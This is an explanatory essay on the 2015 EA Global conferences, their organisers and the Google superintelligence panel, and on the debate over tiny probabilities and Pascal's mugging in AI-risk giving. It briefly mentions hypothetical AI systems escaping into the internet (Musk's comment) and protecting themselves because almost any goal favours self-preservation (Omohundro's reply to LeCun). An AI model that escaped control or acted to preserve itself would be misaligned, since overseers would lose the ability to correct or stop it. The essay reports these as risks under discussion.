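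The main argument against the grant was Paradigm's link with Leverage. Vaughan and Hesketh-Rowe did not find it compelling, because the project was open about its aims and clearly useful. More than 100 people came to the conference, which was for people building the movement's community, and Vaughan gave the closing keynote. CEA promised a separate post about Leverage's relationship to the movement, then decided not to work on it. Tara MacAulay, CEA's previous chief executive, personally donated to the Summit, although she did not think Leverage or Paradigm was a good use of the movement's time or money.

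Some forum users have since claimed that Leverage took over CEA in 2018, when Hesketh-Rowe became CEA's chief executive. Others reject the word "takeover", and both she and Vaughan have denied being involved with Leverage before they left CEA. The EA Newsletter (2018) reported that May that she had moved up from chief operating officer, which looks like an ordinary internal promotion. She says she decided to join Leverage in 2019, after leaving CEA and spending a summer considering what to do next.

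There was contact before then. Hesketh-Rowe had tried some of Leverage's and Paradigm's introspection techniques and found them very useful. Anders said in 2018 that Vaughan, then at CEA, had persuaded him the month before to change his approach to public relations. Such friendly advice gives some reason to wonder how impartially CEA weighed the grant, though it is far from control. Whatever happened in 2018 could not have affected who spoke at Google in 2015.

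## What did the three EA Global conferences of 2015 consist of?

EA Outreach held the conferences in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August, in Melbourne from 14 to 16 August and in Oxford from 28 to 30 August. The content differed from one event to the next, as *Save the date for EA Global in August* had said it would, and so did AI's place in the programme.

The team had fewer than three people for most of 2015, according to its year-end appeal to donors, *What EAO has been doing, what it is planning to do* (Habryka, 2015). Oliver Habryka, one of the organisers, also wrote that some of the staff shared an office with CFAR and MIRI, and that he had helped organise the 2014 Summit. Tyler Alterman, the president of EA Global, was promoting effective altruism full-time at Leverage in December 2014, and Bowerman wrote that he practically felt like part of the EA Outreach team. There was therefore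 some continuity after the handover from Leverage to an Oxford charity, since at least two of the main organisers came from the Bay Area circle, where concern about AI was common.

### Applications, prices and attendance

People had to apply for a place. A comment on *Effective Altruism Summit 2014* gave the deadline as 30 May, and MIRI's newsletter later gave it as 10 June. The Google conference filled up first, even though it had the largest venue Google could offer, according to an organiser's post for LessWrong readers, *Why you should attend EA Global and some other conferences*. The post put Oxford's capacity at 300 and Melbourne's at 100. Oxford later sold out too.

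In the same post, the organiser argued that organisations work better when their members know one another, and that effective altruists had split into clusters that rarely talked: the Bay Area, Oxford, the rationalists, and small groups across Europe. The organiser admitted having little research to support this. One reader asked whether someone who only wanted to donate part of their income should also come, or give the ticket money to a good charity instead.

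That money was about $500, according to the post. *New EA Global Oxford program now live* announced a price $200 lower than the year before, which would mean $400 if the comparison was with the Summit's full price of $600. Alterman wanted to give financial aid to everyone who was accepted and had a good reason for needing it. Donors had covered the scholarships for the conference at Google, but the Oxford conference was still $25,000 short, enough for 50 or 60 full-price tickets. One LessWrong reader considered sponsoring newcomers from Melbourne and proposed staying anonymous by leaving the cash for them inside library books, an idea Alterman loved.

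Attendance is less clear. The organisers announced a total of 400 places for Oxford and Melbourne, but not how many people came, and they gave no figure for Google. EA Outreach later said that total attendance was 400% higher than at the 2014 Summit. If the Summit drew the 175 people its organisers expected, about 875 people attended the three conferences. If Oxford and Melbourne were both full, roughly 475 of them were at Google. The Google conference was certainly smaller than the next one, in Berkeley in 2016. Amy Labenz, who produced that event for CEA, called it the movement's largest gathering to date, with just over 1,000 people.

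| Conference | Venue | Places | Speakers named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain View | Google's Quad campus | Not stated; full | Elon Musk, Nick Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Jacqueline Fuller |
| Melbourne | Not yet chosen when the dates were announced | 100 | Peter Singer, David Pearce |
| Oxford | Saïd Business School | 300; sold out | Dan Ariely, Jaan Tallinn |

### Mountain View beyond AI

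Cat Lavigne, one of the organisers, told the audience at Google, "We're trying to change the world!" The Vox journalist Dylan Matthews quotes her in the opening of his article, which NextBillion reprinted as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015).

*EA Global Videos* (Kaufman, 2015) is the best guide to the sessions. Jeff Kaufman, who spoke at the conference, compiled this index because the recordings were hard to find, and he marked the ones that were missing. William MacAskill, whose book *Doing Good Better* had just come out, opened the conference with an introduction to effective altruism and its history, and closed it with a talk called "The State of the EA Union". In between, the programme had three tracks: "Big Picture", "What to Do" and "The Future of EA".

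Sixteen organisations, twice as many as introduced themselves at the 2013 Summit, reported on their work in two sessions. The first session had reports from GiveWell, Open Philanthropy, The Life You Can Save, GiveDirectly, MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute (a Boston-area group concerned with AI and other existential risks) and the Global Priorities Project (which advised governments). The second had reports from Charity Science, Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours, CEA, CFAR, Animal Charity Evaluators, Leverage and EA Action.

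Jacqueline Fuller, the head of Google.org, Google's charitable arm, gave a featured talk on the future of philanthropy. She directed about $100 million a year of Google's money towards education, development and renewable energy, many times what MIRI could raise. Her talk is listed just before the superintelligence panel in Kaufman's index, so anyone who took a seat early to see Musk would have heard her. Another Google.org employee, Brigitte Gosselink, sat on a panel about ways to fund good work.

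Global poverty had its own session, with Kaufman, economist Eva Vivalt of AidGrade, and GiveDirectly co-founder Michael Faye. Kaufman made the conference's explicit case for putting poverty first. He had expected to be on a panel and found out about two hours beforehand that he was giving a talk, so he skipped lunch to write one. In *Why Global Poverty?*, Kaufman (2015) blamed himself for the mix-up and published a text that he thought was probably closer to his views than what he had said.

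Nick Cooney of The Humane League, the philosopher Jeff Sebo, and Jacy Anthis of Animal Charity Evaluators spoke about farmed animals. Americans kill more than nine billion farm animals a year for food, nearly all of them from factory farms, and campaigns for these animals get little money even from large animal welfare groups. This was a strong reason to give the subject attention, but the organisers handled its supporters badly. The Google conference fell on the same weekend as the National Animal Rights Conference, as a disappointed reader pointed out in a comment on the announcement of the dates. According to a forum user who followed the livestream, the organisers also promised vegan food until the day before and then served some meat. In 2016 CEA served only vegetarian and vegan food, partly out of respect for animal advocates.

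A session on biology and technology covered very different projects. Ryan Phelan's organisation, Revive & Restore, uses genetics to help endangered species and bring back extinct ones. Uma Valeti worked on growing meat from cells, which could spare animals without the need to persuade people to become vegetarian. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke about biotechnology as an existential risk, so concern about extinction at the conference was not confined to AI. Kaufman could find no recording of the talk.

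Much of the rest was practical. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours led a session on the mistakes effective altruists make in their careers, and other speakers covered entrepreneurship, policy and living as an effective altruist. Anna Salamon of CFAR and Ben Hoffman of GiveWell spoke about rationality. That October, the *EA Newsletter* offered attendees of any of the three conferences $1,000 off a CFAR workshop that normally cost $3,900. Kaufman's index also lists a panel on running a local chapter, and the network that supports local groups helped their leaders meet at all three conferences.

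Yudkowsky joined a panel on communicating complex ideas, where he was billed as the author of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, his popular fan fiction, with no mention of MIRI. The speakers in a session of short talks by community members included Alan Fenwick, who had built up the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, and Patrick LaVictoire, a MIRI researcher.

### Melbourne and Oxford

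The Melbourne conference was mostly about ethics and poverty. The organisers put a large batch of recordings online on 28 August, before the Oxford event was under way. *Philosophy and effective altruism* (EA Global, 2015) and the other posts from that day list about fourteen talks and panels that are missing from Kaufman's Mountain View index and so almost certainly come from Melbourne. Singer spoke twice, once about giving and once about animals. Grace Hollister spoke about deworming, Sam Deere about poverty and policy, and Leon Di Stefano about Christianity and effective altruism. David Pearce, a British philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, spoke about "abolitionist bioethics".

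Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, spoke about how to choose between causes. In *Repugnant Interventions*, Greaves (2015) said she wanted to share some of the thoughts that made her head spin. She then joined Singer, Pearce and the virtue ethicist Justin Oakley on a panel about the movement's philosophy.

*Astronomical stakes*, by Niel Bowerman, was the only one of the fourteen talks that was clearly about AI, and it discussed both pandemics and superintelligence as possible existential risks. Bostrom had used the same title for his keynote at Google two weeks earlier. Bowerman had helped to set up EA Outreach, so the organisers evidently thought that the far-future argument belonged in Melbourne too, even without a famous speaker. There may have been other talks on AI that nobody recorded, but the advance coverage mentioned none.

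MOJO News, a student newspaper, previewed the Melbourne conference the day before it opened. Weisz's article, *Giving with your heart, and your head*, named Singer and Pearce as the keynote speakers and was mainly about giving, careers and foreign aid. It did not mention AI. The criticism it reported was of earning to give. Singer had argued, on grounds of replaceability, that a banker who donates may do more good than an Oxfam employee. Richard Meredith, an expert on the social sector, thought this underestimated how much charities depend on getting the best people.

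Much less is known about the Oxford programme. The two speakers featured in the announcement were Dan Ariely, a behavioural economist who wrote *Predictably Irrational*, and Jaan Tallinn, a 2013 keynote speaker from the existential risk side. The announcement does not give the subject of Tallinn's talk. Kate Grant, who runs a charity that pays for surgery for women with childbirth injuries, spoke about its work in Africa and Asia, according to Fistula Foundation's *CEO Kate Grant Speaks at Oxford University* (2015).

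MIRI explained its work in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015), published a few hours before the Oxford conference opened. It credited GiveDirectly, GiveWell and CEA with the movement's public success, then asked in what sense AI safety research was "altruism". Apparently MIRI did not think its readers would find the connection obvious. A participant who described the weekend in Giving What We Can's *EA Global Oxford* (2015) came home with an overflowing inbox and a lesson that applies to any cause, which was to work out the most good you can do and then do it.

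AI was probably more prominent at the Oxford conference than at the Melbourne one, since Tallinn was billed to appear in Oxford and Bostrom's institute is there. Neither event is known to have had anything like the panel at Google, where Musk, Bostrom, Russell and MIRI's new director, Nate Soares, discussed superintelligence.

### How the organisers sold the conference

Publicity for the conferences featured Musk prominently from early on. MIRI's *Grants and fundraisers*, a page of its news from that summer, has three sentences on EA Global. They give the month and places, name Musk as the keynote speaker, and call for applications.

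In July the Huffington Post ran a preview by Nico Pitney under the headline *Elon Musk To Address 'Nerd Altruists' At Google HQ*. It began with Musk, then described GiveWell's research on bed nets, the 10% pledge and 80,000 Hours before turning to his view that advanced AI was the "biggest existential threat". It ended with a list of other topics at the conference: farm animals, cash transfers, earning to give, policy and self-improvement. Although people who saw only the headline and photograph would have remembered Musk, the full article gave a fairly accurate picture of the programme.

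Alterman told the paper that Musk was "almost the perfect effective altruist". His reason was that as a student Musk had asked what the world needed, when most people ask what they are passionate about or good at. That is an argument about choosing a career, and it would have worked equally well if Musk had come to talk about solar power. The organisers seem to have wanted him partly as a model for the ambitious people they hoped to recruit. Alterman gave a similar reason for inviting Olivia Fox Cabane, the author of a book on charisma: effective altruists who became more charming would be better at recruiting talented people. (She is not in Kaufman's index, so she may not have spoken in the end.)

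The conferences were also a chance to win over Musk. EA Outreach counted him and Bill Gates among the influential people it had approached that year. In January he had given $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial, and a donor who gave that much could change the finances of any cause in the movement. The team later estimated that the conferences had brought at most 110 people into effective altruism, and thought the real number was lower.

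CEA came to regret how it had used Musk in its marketing. In *Review of EA Global 2016*, Labenz (2016) wrote that he had taken part in "an AI side event", but that his fame and the team's decision to feature him in some of the marketing had made him the face of the conference. People concluded that the conference was about technology and AI, which the organisers had not intended. Her account of the marketing is convincing, and it is an admission against CEA's interest. "Side event" is harder to accept, because the index lists the panel among the featured talks, straight after Fuller's, and MIRI had told its supporters that Musk was the keynote speaker. Matthews called the panel the "most hyped event" of the conference, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems* repeated the phrase to charity professionals.

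Matthews came to Google as a reporter, but the organisers had also put him on a panel with Pitney about effective altruism and the media.

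## What did Elon Musk and the other speakers say about AI at Google?

The superintelligence panel met on 1 August 2015, the second day of the conference. All four speakers and the moderator had attended a private meeting on the future of AI in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Musk gave $10 million for safety research later that month.

### From Puerto Rico to Mountain View

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) examined what could go wrong once machines reach human-level intelligence. Mainstream computer scientists had paid little attention to such arguments, and GiveWell's staff began their own investigation by trying to find out why, according to its *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence*. In December 2015, Conn wrote in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers had worried about safety at the start of the year, and that Bostrom's book had become increasingly popular since.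 She was writing for the Future of Life Institute, which had worked hard to bring about that change, but GiveWell had noticed the same lack of interest.

The Institute held its meeting in San Juan from 2 to 5 January. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers admitted no journalists, and nobody could share a speaker's words without permission. The scientific committee included the three founders of DeepMind, Google's AI company. It also included Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Peter Norvig of Google, who wrote the standard AI textbook together. Jaan Tallinn helped pay for the event.

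Some sessions dealt with jobs, the law and when human-level AI might arrive. Another, "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", was about what would happen if AI systems could improve themselves and quickly surpassed people. Musk, Bostrom and Tallinn spoke in it, and Yudkowsky joined the discussion. The group photograph shows everyone who later appeared on stage at Google, along with Toby Ord, Luke Muehlhauser and Geoff Anders. Effective altruists were therefore part of this circle before Musk came to their conference.

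Participants in Puerto Rico also circulated an open letter, drafted by Russell, urging researchers to work on making AI as beneficial to society as possible. Hundreds of leading scientists signed it, HuffPost reported, as did Bostrom. Musk's gift was meant to get such research started. By early July the Institute had distributed $7 million, most of it from Musk, according to the *July Open Thread*. That was about 30 times the most that MIRI's predecessor could have raised in its winter 2012 fundraiser. Open Philanthropy also contributed money to the grants programme, and MIRI took part in it.

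Two of the panellists, Russell and Soares, had also debated publicly on 30 June whether superintelligent computers were really a threat, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ITIF panel on superintelligence with Russell and Soares*. The same announcement described Russell as a member of the Institute's board and one of its grant recipients. Musk, who would appear with him at Google, had provided the money for most of the grants.

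Google was an odd place for Musk to give his warning, because he had told his biographer he worried that his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, "could produce something evil by accident". But people at Google were used to hearing about the subject. HuffPost's *Future of AI at SciFoo 2015* (2015) describes a session on the future of AI that Bostrom and Tallinn helped to run at SciFoo, an annual gathering of about 200 people on the same campus.

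### Bostrom's keynote, "Astronomical Stakes"

Bostrom's keynote came before the panel and supplied the moral argument for it. EA Global mentioned only the cost of delaying technology in its one-line description, but in *Astronomical Waste*, his 2003 paper, that cost had led to the case for putting safety first. The fullest summary of *Astronomical stakes* is an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, which may be wrong on details. Together with the 2003 paper, it suggests that the argument went roughly like this:

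1. Given what cosmologists know, there is a finite limit to the happiness that the universe could ever contain. Bostrom calls this total our "cosmic endowment".
2. The total is far greater than anything that progress on Earth alone could achieve.
3. An existential catastrophe would forfeit nearly all of it, so even a slight reduction in the risk is worth an enormous amount.
4. Effective altruists should therefore make reducing existential risk their overriding priority.

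Bostrom had put numbers on this in an earlier passage, which Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes. He estimated that there could be 10⁵² future lives of a hundred years each if people learn to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains on computers. If this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of future lives is 10⁵⁰. Lowering the risk of extinction by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, is then worth 10³⁰ lives.

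Bostrom's answer was a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10²⁰. His figures give ten billion times that number, though the difference is unlikely to change anyone's mind.

According to the abstract, he also took up two objections, one of which comes from infinite ethics. If the universe is infinite, it may already contain infinitely many happy lives. Adding or losing 10⁵² lives would leave the total infinite, so comparing totals no longer gives any reason to prevent extinction. This is a serious problem for Bostrom's argument, and equally for a donor who wants to add up the benefits of bed nets.

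The other objection is that people may be living in a computer simulation, which somebody might switch off long before anyone reaches the stars. This is easier to answer because it only lowers the odds. Someone 99% sure of living in such a simulation would multiply 10³⁰ by 1% and still be left with 10²⁸ lives.

According to the abstract, Bostrom called for a range of approaches, including AI safety and "macro-strategy", the study of which large-scale developments matter most in the long run. He did not conclude that everybody should work on AI, and said that even distributing bed nets could be a very effective way of reducing existential risk. The remark about bed nets is surprising, and the AI system that wrote the abstract may have exaggerated it, though Beckstead had defended ordinary good works on similar grounds. If Bostrom said anything like this, he was not dismissing poverty relief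 as a waste of money.

### The speakers' views on the danger

Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute moderated the panel. Kaufman confirms this in his index and marks the recording as missing. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 a year in review* lists the same four panellists: Musk, Russell, Bostrom and Nate Soares. MIRI reported one remark Bostrom made on stage. Beyond that remark, the only sources for the speakers' positions are what they or their organisations said elsewhere at about that time, and they may have put things differently at Google.

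Dewey described the panel's subject as the relationship between effective altruism, astronomical stakes and AI. Before the conference, he asked effective altruists to send him questions online and planned to put some of them to the panel. One person asked whether AI safety needed money or researchers more, and so whether a technically able person should earn to give or do the research. Others asked what people without mathematical talent could do, whether governments should start to coordinate, and why there was so little discussion of delaying or stopping AI.

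One person proposed that Musk slow progress in computer hardware by hiring semiconductor researchers to work on batteries or rockets, but acknowledged that salaries would then rise and attract more students to the field. A few questioners doubted the premises, and one asked why an AI system as clever as today's AI researchers would make faster progress than they do. But most took the danger for granted and wanted to know what to do about it.

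Of the speakers, Musk expected danger soonest. Some months before the conference, he posted a comment on the website Edge that soon disappeared. *Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves the text. He wrote that the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" lay within five years, or ten at most, and that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast the field was moving. He also wrote that the leading companies recognised the danger and believed they could stop bad systems from escaping into the internet.

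Soares ran MIRI, which published its position later that month. MIRI considered a catastrophe highly probable if AI research stayed on its current course, but much less likely if the field made safety one of its main concerns. It expected researchers to eventually build AI that could outperform people at any intellectual task, possibly within a few decades and quite plausibly during this century, but it was much less specific than Musk about the date. It still proposed mathematical research as the remedy.

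The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) observed that Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions. He and Vincent Müller had instead surveyed AI researchers about when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. According to Open Philanthropy, many of the researchers in recent surveys gave a substantial probability to such machines arriving within 10 to 40 years. Carey's *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015) says the median researcher gives even odds of human-level AI somewhere between 2035 and 2050.

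Musk's ten years would have run out around 2025, a decade before the early end of that range. The two forecasts could both be right, because an AI system could do something seriously dangerous before it could do most people's jobs. But people would plan differently for each. If only five years remained, MIRI would have little time to develop a new branch of mathematics, and much would depend on what companies like DeepMind were already doing.

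All four speakers agreed that the danger was real and that work on it should start now, but many AI researchers disagreed. At a machine learning symposium that Conn reported on that December, Yann LeCun of Facebook and Andrew Ng of Baidu thought human-level AI was too distant to be worth their time. Ng compared worrying about it to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. LeCun saw no reason to build an instinct for self-preservation into a machine. Omohundro had given the standard reply at the 2013 Summit, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to protect itself. The audience at Google would have learned more from hearing Bostrom or Russell answer LeCun than from another speaker who agreed with them.

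### Russell on learning human values

Russell thought the danger came from the ordinary aims of his own field. AI researchers try to build systems that make better decisions, whatever goal the system has. In a passage MIRI quoted, Russell wrote that this was the mainstream aim and "not the secret plot of some lone evil genius". But people are bad at writing down everything they care about. If programmers leave something out of the goal, a more capable system will sacrifice it more efficiently.

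His proposal was to have the machine learn the goal from people. Carey, writing within days of the conference, reported that Russell had argued in a recent talk for more work on "reverse reinforcement learning" and less on fine-tuning deep neural networks. Carey did not say where Russell gave the talk. Most researchers call the method inverse reinforcement learning, and it is easiest to understand next to the ordinary kind:

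1. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers choose a reward, which is a numerical score for outcomes. The system finds out by trial and error which actions earn the most.
2. In the inverse version, the system starts without a reward. It observes how people behave and works out which reward would best explain their choices.
3. It then acts on the goals it has inferred, and revises them as it sees more.

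Suppose a system watches a woman drive to work. She could take a ten-minute route past a school, but she takes a fifteen-minute route around it. The system starts by assigning equal probability to two explanations, that she cares only about saving time or that she also cares about keeping children safe. If she cared only about time, she might take the longer route one day in ten, perhaps to buy coffee. If she also cared about the children, she might take it eight days in ten. After one such morning, the odds are eight to one that she cares about the children. After two, they are 64 to one, or more than 98%, and nobody had to remember to tell the system that children matter.

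The method works only as well as the system's assumptions about people. The woman may not know the shorter route, or may be driving the long way out of habit. A system that treats every mistake as a preference will learn to pursue those mistakes as goals. People also want different things, and watching them does not settle whose wishes should count. Even so, ordinary computer scientists could join this research programme with the tools they had, which was harder to say of MIRI's mathematics.

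Russell wanted less work on neural networks, in line with the goal of making safety techniques advance faster than raw capability, which Carey considered central to the effort. A researcher could agree with Russell about the danger and still reject this part of his advice, for example because neural networks seem the best way to learn what people want.

### What Bostrom meant by a "low" probability

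During the panel, Bostrom rated people's probability of making a difference on AI risk as "low", rather than "medium" or "high". Dylan Matthews, who criticised the conference in Vox, and some other listeners apparently took this to mean that Bostrom thought the danger itself was unlikely. When somebody at MIRI asked him about it, Bostrom said he had meant the chance that "you (for any 'you' in the audience)" would save the world, not the chance of a catastrophe. He compared working on AI risk to volunteering in a presidential election campaign.

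MIRI stood to benefit from this explanation, and Bostrom gave it after the criticism appeared. But it fits his original words, which were about making a difference. Still, the misunderstanding is easy to forgive. Kaufman lists the keynote only two items before the panel, and Bostrom's best-known calculation multiplies a tiny probability by a huge number of lives. Anyone with that calculation in mind would naturally take "low" to mean another tiny probability.

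In an election campaign, the two probabilities are clearly separate. Either candidate may have a good chance of winning, but a single volunteer will almost certainly not decide the result. Rob Wiblin, whom Carey quotes, put a volunteer's chance of swinging a US presidential election at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. Few people would call volunteering irrational just because that chance is so small.

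The same calculation for AI needs some invented numbers. It assumes that 10,000 people spend their careers on AI safety and together reduce the risk of a catastrophe by a quarter. It compares a world where the initial risk was high with one where it was tiny. It counts the deaths of all seven billion people then alive but leaves out future generations.

| | High risk | Tiny risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe if nobody works on it | 20% | 1 in a million |
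| Chance after the work of 10,000 people | 15% | 0.75 in a million |
| Average reduction per person | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 40 billion |
| Expected lives saved per person | 35,000 | about 0.2 |

In both worlds, an audience member's odds of personally making the difference are low. But in the first, a career in AI safety saves 35,000 lives on average, even without counting possible future people. In the second, it saves less than one, and only the enormous number of possible future people could make it look worthwhile. MIRI said it was arguing from the first kind of world and would turn to other projects if it thought the risk was very unlikely.

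Yudkowsky had made the same distinction in 2013. He refused to justify a whole project by multiplying a tiny probability of success by a huge payoff. But once a project has a serious chance of success, each extra dollar will inevitably account for only a small part of that chance, and he saw nothing wrong with that. MIRI compared this to saving for a child's education. A particular $100 is unlikely to change the child's prospects, but it may still be a sensible investment because it adds to the existing savings.

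The table assumes that 10,000 people could lower the risk by a quarter, and nobody in 2015 had evidence for such a figure. If their work achieved nothing, the expected number of lives saved would be zero in both columns, however likely the catastrophe was. Bostrom's clarification therefore answered people who thought he considered AI harmless, but it didn't help donors who believed in the danger and doubted that research so far in advance could reduce it.

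## Was the criticism of AI risk's prominence at EA Global sound?

Dylan Matthews published his criticism in Vox on 10 August 2015, eight days after the conference at Google ended. He was a friendly critic. He had covered people who earn to give for the Washington Post, and in the Vox article he credited GiveWell with saving lives and effective altruists with taking factory farming seriously. He also knew the case for worrying about AI, because he had read *Superintelligence* and interviewed Bostrom about it a year earlier.

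Matthews made several charges that people often conflate. He thought the movement was turning from poverty to AI, and that its arguments for doing so relied on tiny probabilities. He disliked hearing attendees call global poverty a "rounding error". He suspected that a white, male, technical membership was favouring its own field, and he worried that safety research might hasten the danger from AI. He also feared that "meta" charities could produce a movement better at expanding itself than at helping anyone.

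### From poverty to AI

Matthews wrote that effective altruism had begun mostly as a fight against global poverty and was "becoming more and more about funding computer science research", and that talk of existential risk had dominated the conference. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalled that most of his conversations with attendees that weekend had been about AI. His recollection is good evidence of what a visitor could encounter, but one reporter's conversations are a small sample of a conference with hundreds of people.

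AI risk was less prominent in effective altruist funding than at the conference. In August 2015 GiveWell put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. In 2012, donors had already given more than four times that combined sum on GiveWell's advice. Musk's $10 million was much larger than the two budgets, but it came from one man, went to researchers through the Future of Life Institute, and was not money that effective altruists had diverted from bed nets.

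Michelle Hutchinson and a colleague replied to Matthews on behalf of the Centre for Effective Altruism. They wrote that the people preparing for advanced AI were a minority, and that Giving What We Can, GiveWell, The Life You Can Save and Charity Science all still worked mainly on the developing world. They argued that working out which problems to tackle had always been half of effective altruism, so members were bound to reach different conclusions, and they called the movement a "big tent". This is a fair answer to anyone who thought poverty no longer had a place in the movement, but it doesn't address Matthews's worry about where the movement was heading, since it could stay open to many causes while most of its members shifted toward one.

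Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, suggested in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) that supporters of a popular view can mistake equal treatment of an unpopular one for bias against themselves. Some of the poverty campaigners at Google may have felt this way. But this explanation only works if AI got no more than its fair share, which has to be established separately.

In *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* (2015), Jeff Kaufman, who had made the case for global poverty at the conference, said he thought the advocates of AI risk work were wrong, though not obviously so. The disagreement depended on whether it matters morally to bring additional people into existence, how well people can make progress without good feedback, and how AI research would develop. His main argument was that most people who discover effective altruism and give to AI safety would otherwise have spent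 the money on themselves, so poverty charities lose little.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 100 newcomers each give $3,000 a year, 80 of them to poverty charities and 20 to MIRI, and that five of those 20 used to give the same amount to Oxfam. Poverty charities would gain $240,000 a year and lose $15,000. Kaufman had no data on the real proportions, but they would have to be very different for poverty charities to lose money overall. His argument is weaker for things other than donations, because a conference has limited hours and a talented graduate who goes to work on AI cannot also run a malaria programme.

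Matthews's charge was exaggerated as a description of the movement in 2015, but it was a rather good forecast. A later memo to the movement's leaders, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, describes a movement in which some people want to return to "classic" causes such as global health and others expect effective altruism to fade away as AI safety becomes a movement of its own. The memo recommends that the movement take as its mission the transition to a world with human-level AI.

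### Tiny probabilities and enormous numbers

When Matthews raised doubts about AI work at the conference, people commonly replied that even a very small chance of reducing the risk beats poverty relief, because 10⁵² future people might depend on it. Matt Ball (2021), in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)*, reprinted the exchange with approval, including Matthews's counterexample. A wizard announces that humanity will die out unless you give him $10 to cast a spell. You are almost certain he is lying, but a tiny chance that he is honest, multiplied by 10⁵² lives, means that your $10 saves 10³² lives in expectation. By the same reasoning, you should pay him.

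This is Pascal's mugging. The name plays on Pascal's wager, in which a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it rational to believe in God. Matthews took the puzzle from Bostrom, but Ryan Carey pointed out in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* that the puzzle originated with Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, who had presented it as an unsolved problem, not as advice. A contributor to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015) had already made the same accusation, calling worry about superintelligent machines "the smart person's Kool Aid".

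One proposed solution is to let the probability fall as the stakes rise. The EA Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* describes a rule under which the chance that anyone has the power to affect 10ⁿ people is roughly 1 in 10ⁿ. A mugger who offers to save a thousand people then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to, and one who offers to save 10⁵² has a chance of 10⁻⁵². The expected value of both offers is one life, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more. The entry adds that the puzzle does not seem to affect the case for AI safety. That may be true of the case based on people now alive, but anyone who uses the rule to dismiss the mugger should also apply it to Bostrom's 10⁵² lives, and would then need strong evidence that people today are in a position to affect so many.

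Matthews also objected that the probabilities were "literally just made up". He compared two guesses, 10⁻¹⁷ and 10⁻⁶⁵, for how much a $1,000 gift to MIRI would reduce the risk of extinction. Carey replied using rounder figures, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁰. The results below assume that 10⁵² future lives are at stake.

| Chance that $1,000 prevents extinction | Expected lives saved | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
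| 10⁻¹⁵ | 10³⁷ | Carey's shorthand |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 10³⁵ | Matthews, for a brilliant donation |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 100 | Carey's shorthand |
| 10⁻⁵² | 1 | The point where $1,000 saves one life |
| 10⁻⁶⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | Matthews, for a miserable donation |

Carey's shorthand leaves out part of the argument. Saving 100 lives for $1,000 would be far better value than bed nets, so even his lower figure makes MIRI the better donation. The donation becomes a poor one only somewhere below 10⁻⁵².

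Matthews thought nobody could tell which row of such a table they were in. A charity that hands out bed nets can compare deaths in villages with and without them. Nobody in 2015 could compare outcomes with and without an extra $1,000 of AI research, because no superintelligent machine had ever appeared. No experience could show whether the true figure was nearer 10⁻¹⁷ or 10⁻⁶⁵, which differ by a factor of 10⁴⁸, yet the donor's decision depended on it.

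Alexander replied on Slate Star Codex that people can tell these numbers apart, because 10⁻⁶⁵ is far too small to be the probability that something like a donation to a research institute works. To show how small, he invented a story in which a researcher is about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado sucks him into the air. A meteorite hits him on the way up, and terrorists blow up the building he lands on. A newspaper reports that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election, and the dead man's pocket holds a winning lottery ticket, his second in two weeks. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for all of this and got 10⁻⁶⁵. Giving the MIRI donation the same odds means claiming that it is no more likely to work than this story is to come true.

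Alexander's argument is funny, and it refutes the figure of 10⁻⁶⁵. It assumed a 1 in 10,000 chance that Trump would face Sanders. Trump won the Republican nomination the following year and Sanders came second for the Democratic one, so that guess looks much too low. People easily invent probabilities that are too small, which was Alexander's point, but that is also a reason to share Matthews's distrust of invented probabilities in general.

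A more basic problem with Matthews's point about precision is that a donor doesn't need to choose between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻⁵⁰. As Carey told a commenter, uncertainty about a probability reduces to a single probability. If the donor thinks each figure equally likely to be right, the overall chance is their average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the donation saves 5 × 10³⁶ lives in expectation. If the donor gives the higher figure only one chance in a million, the answer is still 10³¹ lives. Almost any beliefs about the probability lead to an enormous number, which is a good reason to distrust the method, and the wizard example shows this better than the made-up decimals do.

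Precision does matter when a donation might also do harm. A commenter under Carey's reply noted in passing that AI research might speed up the catastrophe despite everyone's caution. If $1,000 has a 10⁻¹⁵ chance of preventing extinction and an equal chance of causing it, the expected gain is zero. If the chance of causing it is twice as large, the expected loss is 10³⁷ lives. Nobody could tell which of two such small chances is bigger, and in that case Matthews is right that the calculation is no use to a donor.

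### The case without tiny probabilities

Most of the people Matthews was criticising denied that they needed odds as small as 10⁻⁵⁰. Carey drew a comparison with a volunteer in a presidential campaign, whose chance of swinging the result is 1 in 10 million even on the low estimate. That is 10⁴³ times as large as 10⁻⁵⁰.

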